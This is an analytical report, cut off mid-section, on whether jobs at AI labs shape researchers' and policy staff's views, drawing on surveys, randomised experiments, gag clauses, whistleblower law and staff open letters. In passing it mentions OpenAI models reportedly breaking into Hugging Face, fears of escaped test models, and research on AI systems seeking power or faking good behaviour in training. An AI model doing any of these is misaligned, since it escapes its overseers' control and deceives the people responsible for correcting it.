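*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and compares respondents in industry with those in academia. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% in both groups. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about how advanced AI would turn out overall. Their median probability was 12.75% for an "extremely good" outcome, against 10% in academia, and 30% for an outcome that was good on balance, against 25%. The medians for bad outcomes were identical.

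The small gap in hopefulness could arise because company jobs make people optimistic or because optimists are more eager to work for companies. A survey that reaches each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Most AI researchers at companies have never worked at a frontier lab, so a strong effect inside a few labs might not show up in the industry average.

Respondents' estimates varied more with how much they had thought about the question than with where they worked. Those who had thought about extinction a lot gave a median estimate of 9%, while those who had thought about it little gave 5%. Lab staff often discuss the subject, which might raise their estimates. But people who were already worried are also more likely to think about it, so this gap, too, could have existed before they thought about it much.

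In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Its panel had 76 industry members, enough to detect a large gap between industry and the rest but not a subtle one. The institute also surveyed the panel on timelines in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat the best professionals in nearly all desk jobs.

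*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals how fast companies should build general AI. Safety researchers mostly wanted it "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals held a range of views, with about 36% preferring rapid development. Judging by the published percentages, only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so the 36% was probably five people.

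The clearest divide between lab and university researchers appears in interviews. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and then improve itself ever faster. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. Most of the current lab staff saw a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research. The academics' views varied more, with several expecting major obstacles, and the former lab researchers had mixed views.

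Their explanations cover most of the ways a job can change someone's mind. A former lab researcher thought the main reason was first-hand experience, because people inside had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be wrong, which would count as new information. Lab staff also said their leaders brought up these subjects and encouraged staff to discuss them, which may be healthy openness or a form of social pressure. Others pointed out that labs have investors to impress and a motive to exaggerate.

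But universities put pressure on people too. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of runaway AI progress in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of the culture. A professor who begins to talk about self-improving AI after moving to a lab may be giving in to new colleagues, or may just feel less pressure from old ones. Academics are still a useful comparison group, but not a neutral one.

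Participants at the labs mentioned a selection effect, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Selection alone can produce a big gap. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers think AI will soon automate their work and 800 don't, and that the labs hire 30 of the believers and 20 of the doubters. The labs' staff would then be 60% believers, compared with 18% of everyone else, although nobody had changed their mind. If 10 of the doubters later quit because they disagreed with their colleagues, the believers' share would rise to 75%. Someone who surveyed the staff before and after those departures might wrongly conclude that working at the labs had changed people's views.

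Field and colleagues didn't claim that their sample was representative. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, ten of whom they found through referrals and professional contacts. They also used Claude, which Anthropic makes, to sort the anonymised transcripts into categories. There is no sign that this skewed the results, but they could easily have avoided using a lab's model in a study of how lab staff think.

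The participants were split over "red lines", fixed limits on AI development that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies, but almost all favoured rules requiring more transparency. Anthropic has asked for transparency rules too, so a policy expert who argues for them after joining the company holds a view that is common outside it.

Opinions outside the labs have also changed a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists successive surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that can outdo humans at every task moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. Someone who joined a lab in 2018 and now expects powerful AI 14 years sooner may have shifted no further than people who stayed outside. The surveys didn't sample the same people each time, so they don't show how any one person's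 opinion changed.

### What researchers publish after a move

Publication records can track large numbers of researchers through a change of job. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) matched researchers who moved from universities to companies with similar researchers who stayed. After the move, their work rose in the citation rankings and then slipped a little each year. The paper did not compare their research topics before and after the move, leaving that to future work. That comparison would be better evidence of changing views, because it could show whether people who join companies stop studying subjects that embarrass companies, such as surveillance or biased algorithms.

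Miserocchi and her co-authors found that five years after moving, researchers at top firms were publishing about 57% less than researchers who had taken tenure-track posts. They published about 46% fewer AI papers and about 65% fewer other computer science papers. Their work therefore shifted towards the subject the company was paying for, which is little evidence of a change in their convictions.

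The effect on the quality of their work is less clear. After researchers moved to industry, their papers tended to become less novel and less influential, according to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who went to top firms produced more of the most highly cited AI papers after the move, and fewer of the most cited papers in other areas. Both findings may be right, because researchers' papers can become less influential on average even as more of them are among the most highly cited.

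In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) also used US Census Bureau pay records, and tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades (summarised in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*). People who moved permanently from academia to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, took out more than six times as many patents, and earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. They didn't study whether the extra pay changed the researchers' opinions.

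A researcher who stops publishing on algorithmic bias after joining a lab may have decided that it matters less than she used to think. She may equally be busy, or her employer may not let her publish, and outsiders can't tell which from her public record. Most people who move to a lab publish much less afterward, so outsiders can compare the earlier and later views of only the few who keep writing, as Dean Ball has. Those few may be the people whose employers had least reason to worry about what they would write.

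These studies also show that a "before" measurement has to be taken early. Researchers who later joined top firms were publishing faster than their peers before they left, especially on AI. The firms may have picked people whose careers were already rising, or the researchers may have been writing to attract recruiters. If a think-tank scholar also wrote to attract recruiters, a comparison that began in her last year there would understate how much the job had changed her views.

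The people who move are unusual in other ways. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to go to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. So comparing lab staff with the average professor means comparing people who differed in age, ambition and success before any company hired them. These studies are about computer scientists, and nobody seems to have done the same for policy writers, who publish in newsletters and think-tank reports that the big databases mostly miss.

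### Experiments that assign sides at random

Experimenters can remove the selection effect by randomly assigning people a side to argue. They can also give everyone the same information, so any difference of opinion between the two sides must come from the assignment.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair acted for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and both read the same case file. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge would award, with a reward for a close guess. Students acting for the motorcyclist expected larger awards than those acting for the driver.

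Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to reach a settlement. Only 6% failed when they read the file first, and their guesses about the judge were much closer together. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how the students took in the evidence.

If lab staff are like these students, the job should affect their opinions on new questions more than the opinions they already held. An expert who studied export controls for ten years before joining a lab read most of the evidence before she had a side, so her views on the subject may not change much. But she will already be an employee when she first reads about next year's bill or a rival's next model. Ball had to judge Kimi K3 this way within two weeks of starting at OpenAI.

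In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied people with much more practice at arguing, debaters at international competitions. The organisers randomly assign each debater a side of a motion to defend. The economists asked debaters about facts that bore on the motion and how strong they thought their own position was. Debaters' factual beliefs and their confidence in their position both shifted towards the side they had been assigned. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but neither an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed them.

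The reward helps to separate knowledge bias from reporting bias. If the debaters had only been pretending to believe their side, they would have had a reason to stop when accuracy paid ten times as much. Their bias persisted, so they had probably persuaded themselves. A lab employee who says her job hasn't changed her views could also be sincere but wrong.

Working at a lab could change people's views much more than competitive debating does. Debaters defend a position for an afternoon, have no financial stake in it, and may have to argue the opposite side in the next round, while a lab's policy staff defend roughly the same positions for years among people who hold them. The effect could also be smaller, since most policy staff already agreed with the side they joined and had less room to change. Some may learn, as lawyers do, to keep the case they argue separate from what they think, though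 experienced debaters have practised this more than almost anyone and it didn't fully prevent their views from shifting.

### People who wrote down their views

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left one of the more useful records. He had worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy since early 2019 and had written reports on whether AI systems might seek power and whether they might fake good behaviour during training. He then took a job at Anthropic, helping to write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He explained his reasons before his first day in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was substantial and supported restraint in building more capable systems, but still thought the job might be the most useful thing he could do.

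Joe Carlsmith wrote the essay before he started the job, so it gives no evidence of whether the job has changed his views. Readers will be able to compare it with his later writing, since he still publishes independently, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. The essay is an imperfect baseline because he had already accepted the job, and he showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. His reports from his years at the foundation are a better baseline, although the foundation's main funder had himself invested in Anthropic.

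Carlsmith acknowledged in advance "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives", even though he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or watch its equity lose its value. Someone who commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that he shouldn't take equity at all, because anyone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation shows that the company ought to stop. Carlsmith's precautions make it easier for him to quit, but refusing equity would also remove one motive for overlooking such a problem. Refusing equity is the better precaution if people persuade themselves without knowing it.

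Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks no precaution will work. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people who expect to influence a lab from inside that they are "deluded" and should quit. She thinks the money, the prestige and the hope of fixing the problem make it hard to leave. Her claim is difficult to test as she puts it, because her supporters could dismiss any employee who reports no change as already corrupted. A milder version, that staff become less critical of their employer the longer they stay, is testable, and the debating experiment makes it plausible.

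Career advisers have changed their minds about the labs without working at one. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, rewrote its June 2023 advice because events over the following year had made it more concerned about working for the labs, though it still thought that some people should (Koehler, 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). The article's current version calls the labs an important option whose impact is hard to assess. A lab employee who grew warier of her employer in 2024 may have been reacting to the same events.

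The advice also affects who applies. It is for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so those who follow it are already worried when they join a lab. If a lab's safety staff sound more alarmed than the average professor, this may be part of the reason. Selection can bring in people whose views are inconvenient for the company as well as people whose views suit it.

People who have left a lab could help separate the possible causes. If social pressure changed someone's views, those views should drift back once the person has other colleagues, while anything learned from confidential tests should stay. Self-persuasion might or might not fade. In one second-hand story, an OpenAI employee thought hard about whether his job was doing any good and decided that it was. Within a few months of quitting, he was appalled by concerns he had earlier brushed aside. That sounds like pressure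 wearing off, but nobody knows how many former employees have instead decided that their old colleagues were right. People who quit a job also often look for reasons to be glad they did.

Paul Christiano's record spans several employers. In 2023, a month after he became one of Anthropic's trustees, he wrote in favour of policies by which AI companies promise to match their safety measures to their models' abilities. Anthropic had just published the first of these, so critics could say he was endorsing his new organisation's favourite idea. But in the same post he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that an enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk further. Three years later, when he joined OpenAI's board, he was still saying that the industry wasn't on course to make AI safe enough. His 2023 post combines support with reservations, as one would expect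 from someone who sincerely agrees with part of a lab's programme. It also shows why a single favourable statement after a new appointment is poor evidence that the appointment caused it.

### Did Anthropic's founders drift towards acceleration?

Some critics in the AI safety movement say the views of Anthropic's founders have drifted. The founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and said they would put safety first. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had also kept the first version of Claude, trained in 2022, unreleased for use in safety research. A month later TechCrunch reported on a leaked investor pitch that described Anthropic's plan to build a model ten times more capable than any then available. By October 2024 it was the first company to release a model that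 could operate a web browser by itself.

The critics also cite Anthropic's lobbying. When California considered the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, the company objected to letting the state sue developers before any harm had occurred, and it gave the bill lukewarm support only after legislators amended it.

Parts of the critics' account suggest that the founders changed less than this implies. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Dario Amodei arguing around 2019 that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible, though without releasing them immediately. He co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several other future founders of Anthropic contributed to it. So the belief that safety-minded people should build the most powerful models first predates Anthropic. Some of the harshest critics say that the founders were accelerating AI from the start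 and only talked as though they weren't. If they are right, this is a selection effect, because people who thought building such models was unacceptable didn't start a company to build them.

Anthropic's release policy changed, and the company explained why in 2023. It said it had held Claude back when Claude would have been ahead of anything the public could use, and began releasing it once the gap had narrowed. By this account, the founders applied the same rule to new circumstances. A sceptic could argue that the company did much to change those circumstances, and that a rule allowing release whenever competitors have caught up will usually permit it.

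Defenders also argue that the technology was coming anyway, so it was better for careful people to be at the front. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts strict safety rules pushes its rivals to copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies soon after Anthropic. Critics reply that no other company was spending heavily on language models before OpenAI did, and that even Google, which invented the underlying design, held back until ChatGPT came out. Neither side can test what would have happened otherwise. The dispute is mostly about whether the founders' strategy was right, and someone can think it was a mistake without thinking the founders changed their minds.

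Money had some effect on the company's conduct, by Amodei's own account. In a leaked memo, he told staff he had decided to seek investment from Gulf states ruled by authoritarian governments. He had written publicly that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, and he expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy. He also thought the prospect of further investment would give these governments some influence, and that refusing them might become harder later. The memo was private, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than a press release would be. A survey of his opinions of authoritarian governments before and after the decision might have found no change, even though the company was seeking their money.

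## How freely can lab staff disagree with their employer in public?

Dario Amodei's memo about Gulf investment became public through a leak. An employee who wants to disagree openly with her lab has to consider her contract, her shares, her manager, and whether she could achieve more by arguing in private.

### What holds staff back

Confidentiality agreements restrict facts more than opinions. A researcher can usually write that the industry is moving too fast, but she can't cite the confidential test result that convinced her. A non-disparagement agreement is broader because it forbids her to criticise the company even when she reveals nothing confidential.

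Equity gives lab staff a reason to delay public disagreement. Shares normally vest in stages, and an employee who leaves forfeits whatever hasn't vested. If she expects a public quarrel to end in her departure, she keeps more shares by putting it off until the next vesting date, and she usually faces the same incentive again after that date.

Companies also review what their staff publish. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later advised its executives and board, left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on every subject he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them, but the limits had become too much for him.

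Some lab staff keep quiet in public because they hope to change company policy from within. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he spent months urging the company to put stronger limits on a Pentagon contract before he quit (Kanchwala, 2026, *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*). During those months, outsiders couldn't have told whether he approved of the contract.

Fear of punishment is harder to measure. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from this.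 They are campaigning for a stronger law, but their point holds even if OpenAI's account is true, because her colleagues can't check it.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake.

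The news site Vox reported the terms in May. OpenAI soon said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this reversal to the press coverage, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report crimes and other breaches, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

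The agreements had also misled outsiders, who didn't know that OpenAI had bought some of its former employees' silence. In the worked example of an employee who voices some of her criticisms, her silence about a criticism lowered the chance that it was true from 50% to 42%. If a contract stops her from voicing any, her silence is no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. Such a contract also makes sincere praise from former staff less convincing, because they weren't free to say the opposite.

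Kokotajlo, who did not sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at the company. Signing would probably have prevented him from saying this publicly.

### The rules now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from preventing certain employees, through a contract or policy, from reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not punish them for reporting it either. Employees can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel.

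The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the recipients it names. It was written for people like a safety tester who tells the attorney general that her lab is hiding a dangerous result. It does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper first, and it does not protect a policy specialist who writes an article against the company's position on a bill.

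British law has a similar gap. It voids any part of a worker's contract that would prevent a "protected disclosure", a report in the public interest about, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. This usually doesn't protect an engineer who says her employer shouldn't sell AI to an army, because such sales are generally legal.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that Liguori objected to work already under way, not to a future catastrophe. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the same clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers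 Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current staff then checked their own contracts and some found the clause.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said Google had already removed the lifetime part for new hires. Existing contracts didn't change, and staff told the Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. One thought that if the company couldn't enforce the clause, the only reason to keep it was to intimidate people.

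The employee has a point, because a clause can silence people even if it is never tested in court. Most of them can't afford to find out whether a judge would uphold it. Google says that its policies prohibit retaliation and that staff have channels for raising concerns (Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*), but neither assurance gives a former employee anything she could show a lawyer.

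In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive whose critical memoir Meta disputes, asked him to make the change retrospective and argued that AI insiders need protection too. Burnham's plan, as he described it, would not have helped Liguori, who wanted to criticise a contract.

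### The Pentagon dispute

Many lab employees disagree with their employers in public. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

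The leaders didn't do what their employees asked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Google announced a classified deal in April, although about 600 of its employees had reportedly opposed it. Staff protests had more effect in 2018, when they helped persuade Google not to renew its work analysing drone footage for the military.

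In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They said they were acting in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Their employers could easily share that view, since the government could blacklist them too. But the OpenAI signatories took a rival's side in the same weeks that Amodei was accusing their chief executive, Sam Altman, of telling "straight up lies", so it's hard to see them as following the company's line.

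### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

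The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei, Dean Ball and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said much the same on a podcast. Employees at either company who signed were agreeing with their employer, so the letter is poor evidence that staff can disagree.

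Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or questions from a future employer.

The letter is better evidence of what some staff believe, but not of what most believe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi quoted an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google figure is the least reliable, because some signatories worked elsewhere in Google, including Google Cloud. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on well-known people, so the names are more impressive than the percentages. Many who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it.

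The cautious wording helps to explain why so many people signed. Thezvi thought the organisers had gone about as far as they could without losing important names. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accused them of "softpedaling". He thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean escaped test models, while the signatories could take it to mean human extinction.

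*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff of such bitter rivals agreed. But each company would lose ground if it slowed down alone, so each gains from a rule that binds all of them. Agreement among their staff therefore counts for less than agreement among people with unrelated interests would.

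Critics called the letter an attempt at regulatory capture or a way to hype the companies' products. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed it, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere (O'Callahan 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He is well placed to judge their sincerity, but his reply addresses only reporting bias, not knowledge bias.

The comments that some signatories added are better evidence of their freedom to disagree than their signatures are. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race". His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for AI systems with harmful goals, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Both men commented under their own names and went well beyond OpenAI's statement.

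Signing the Pentagon letter probably took more courage than signing "Pacing the Frontier", but more OpenAI and Google employees did it, nearly 900 in all. "Pacing the Frontier" had 521 signatories from the two companies on its first day, and would have had only 711 by 2 August even if all 190 people who signed later had worked there. The organisers may have recruited differently, but staff evidently don't need their employer's approval to sign a letter.

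### Critics inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

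Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan thought could approach $2 trillion, so Hubinger's admission is hard to dismiss as marketing. Marks said he was speaking for himself, and Hubinger's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum has a similar disclaimer. In a comment on the forum, Hubinger called Anthropic "very good" and told readers to bear in mind that he works there.

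Hubinger and Marks also had unusual freedom to speak. Amodei himself warns of catastrophe, and Anthropic presents itself as the lab that takes the danger most seriously, so an employee who says the danger is grave is agreeing with part of the company's message. A current employee who said that Anthropic should not have released a particular model, or that its lobbyists had misled Congress, would test that freedom more. Public examples of such criticism are hard to find.

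Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because they start to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios noted that earlier protesters, particularly at Google, had mostly left after years, when their shares had presumably vested. NDTV similarly observed that most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe.

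Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wanted would probably lower the value of those shares. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. His warning was about what the pressure to race would do later, and outsiders can assess much of that argument without his inside knowledge.

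### Research done inside the labs

Labs employ economists and social scientists to study how AI affects the world. Governments use their findings, but the labs decide which ones to publish.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on a WIRED report. At least one other member of the team had resigned. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release studies of AI's economic harms.

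After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the executive Ball now reports to, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems (Particle News). An economist who finds that AI is destroying a certain kind of job may have no solution to offer, and if her employer expects one, she has a reason to choose another subject. The memo could, however, be an ordinary request for useful work.

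OpenAI replied that the team had grown under its chief economist and still produced rigorous analysis. The team reports to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who also runs the company's lobbying. OpenAI (2024) announced the chief economist's appointment under "Global Affairs" and gave him the task of helping to spread AI's benefits as well as studying its effects. The way OpenAI set up the team therefore gives some support to the accusation of advocacy, whatever happened to any single paper.

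WIRED's sources were anonymous, and outsiders haven't seen the studies that OpenAI supposedly held back. Cunningham now measures AI capabilities at METR, which also investigates the labs. He has more freedom there, but METR's reputation depends on its independence from companies like OpenAI, his former employer.

Anthropic made larger promises in March 2026, when it opened the Anthropic Institute, an in-house think tank with about 30 people. The institute combined the teams that study AI's effects on society, track its effects on jobs and test models for dangerous abilities. Jack Clark stopped running public policy to lead it. Its founding members included Zoe Hitzig, who had left OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

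Clark was asked what would happen if the institute's findings made Anthropic look bad. He said that the founders shared "similar values" on disclosure and that he and Amodei had recently agreed on the importance of transparency. He added that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may pursue goals other than profit (Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*). None of this requires the company to publish anything. The institute also has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. The company divides whatever it hasn't dedicated to pre-training its frontier models week by week, according to what seems most important.

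Clark's best argument was commercial. "People tend to buy trust," he said, and he called safety research a profit centre. If customers prefer a company that admits its faults, Anthropic can publish some embarrassing results without losing money overall. The argument fails when a result would lose more sales than the honesty would gain, and those are the results outsiders most need to see. Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI don't test the promise much, since they support the policies it already wants. The institute's planned study of people's emotional dependence on chatbots would be a better test, because a bad result would be about Anthropic's own product.

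The institute does not report to the policy team, which now has a different head, so it is further from the lobbyists than OpenAI's economists are. But it is still part of the company, and its director ran the policy team for more than five years.

### Are leavers more believable than stayers?

Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI affected how people took his statements, and that they often dismissed claims of rapid AI progress as hype when industry staff made them. He hoped that leaving would make him less biased and change how people received his views. He would lose access to inside information, but he thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency.

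Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences agree with him. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within days, but view counts don't measure whether people believed it. Many others had resigned with similar warnings, and Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this one spread when theirs hadn't. The forfeited shares can't have made the post go viral, since Coxon revealed them only afterward. If leaving were enough to be believed, the earlier resignations should have had more effect.

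People who leave labs have biases too. They may want to justify a decision that lost them money and friends, and some join a competitor, as Hitzig did. Others still own shares in the company they left, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

Staff who speak out after leaving are also very unrepresentative of lab staff as a whole. In February 2026, when several researchers quit or issued warnings in the same week, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that most people at the labs remained optimistic that they could steer the technology safely. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are alarmed about its conduct. In one year, 20 of the alarmed employees and 45 of the others leave. Ten of the alarmed leavers explain their departure in public, but only one of the others does, because few people publicly explain a move to a better-paid job. A reader would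 then see 11 public resignations, ten of them from alarmed people, and might conclude that nearly everyone at the lab is alarmed, when the true share is 10%.

The remaining staff at the hypothetical lab are, as a group, slightly less worried than before, so surveying only them would mislead in the other direction. Kokotajlo's count of safety staff at OpenAI suggests that this effect can be large within one team. If the 14 or so who had left were the most worried, a survey of the 16 who remained would have overstated how safe OpenAI's specialists thought the company was.

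Coxon's warning was more persuasive than most because Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed at the company, confirmed parts of it. Coxon could speak without worrying about vesting. Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose, but they also had up-to-date knowledge of the company and no resignation to justify.

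## What has been found about revolving doors in other industries?

Most evidence about people who join or leave AI labs comes from individual cases such as Coxon's, because few of these people make decisions that researchers can count. Economists have better evidence about patent examiners, credit analysts and government lawyers, because many of these people leave for the companies they used to judge, and researchers can look up their earlier decisions.

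Two competing theories explain how officials behave when they might want a job in the industry they oversee. Under the leniency theory, they go easy on companies that could hire them. Economists call this "rent seeking", or a "quid pro quo" if the company hires them in return for a favour. Under the effort theory, also called the "human capital" hypothesis, officials work harder, because companies want people who know the rules well and a strong record is the best proof of that knowledge.

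Officials could also impress employers in ways the public wouldn't want, such as by writing needlessly complicated rules. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) describes the argument that bank regulators have a reason to write sophisticated rules, because banks will pay for people who understand them.

### Patent examiners and credit analysts

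Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through law firms, which also hire many former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while one who leaves with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. The cover sheet of every application shows the examiner which law firm sent it.

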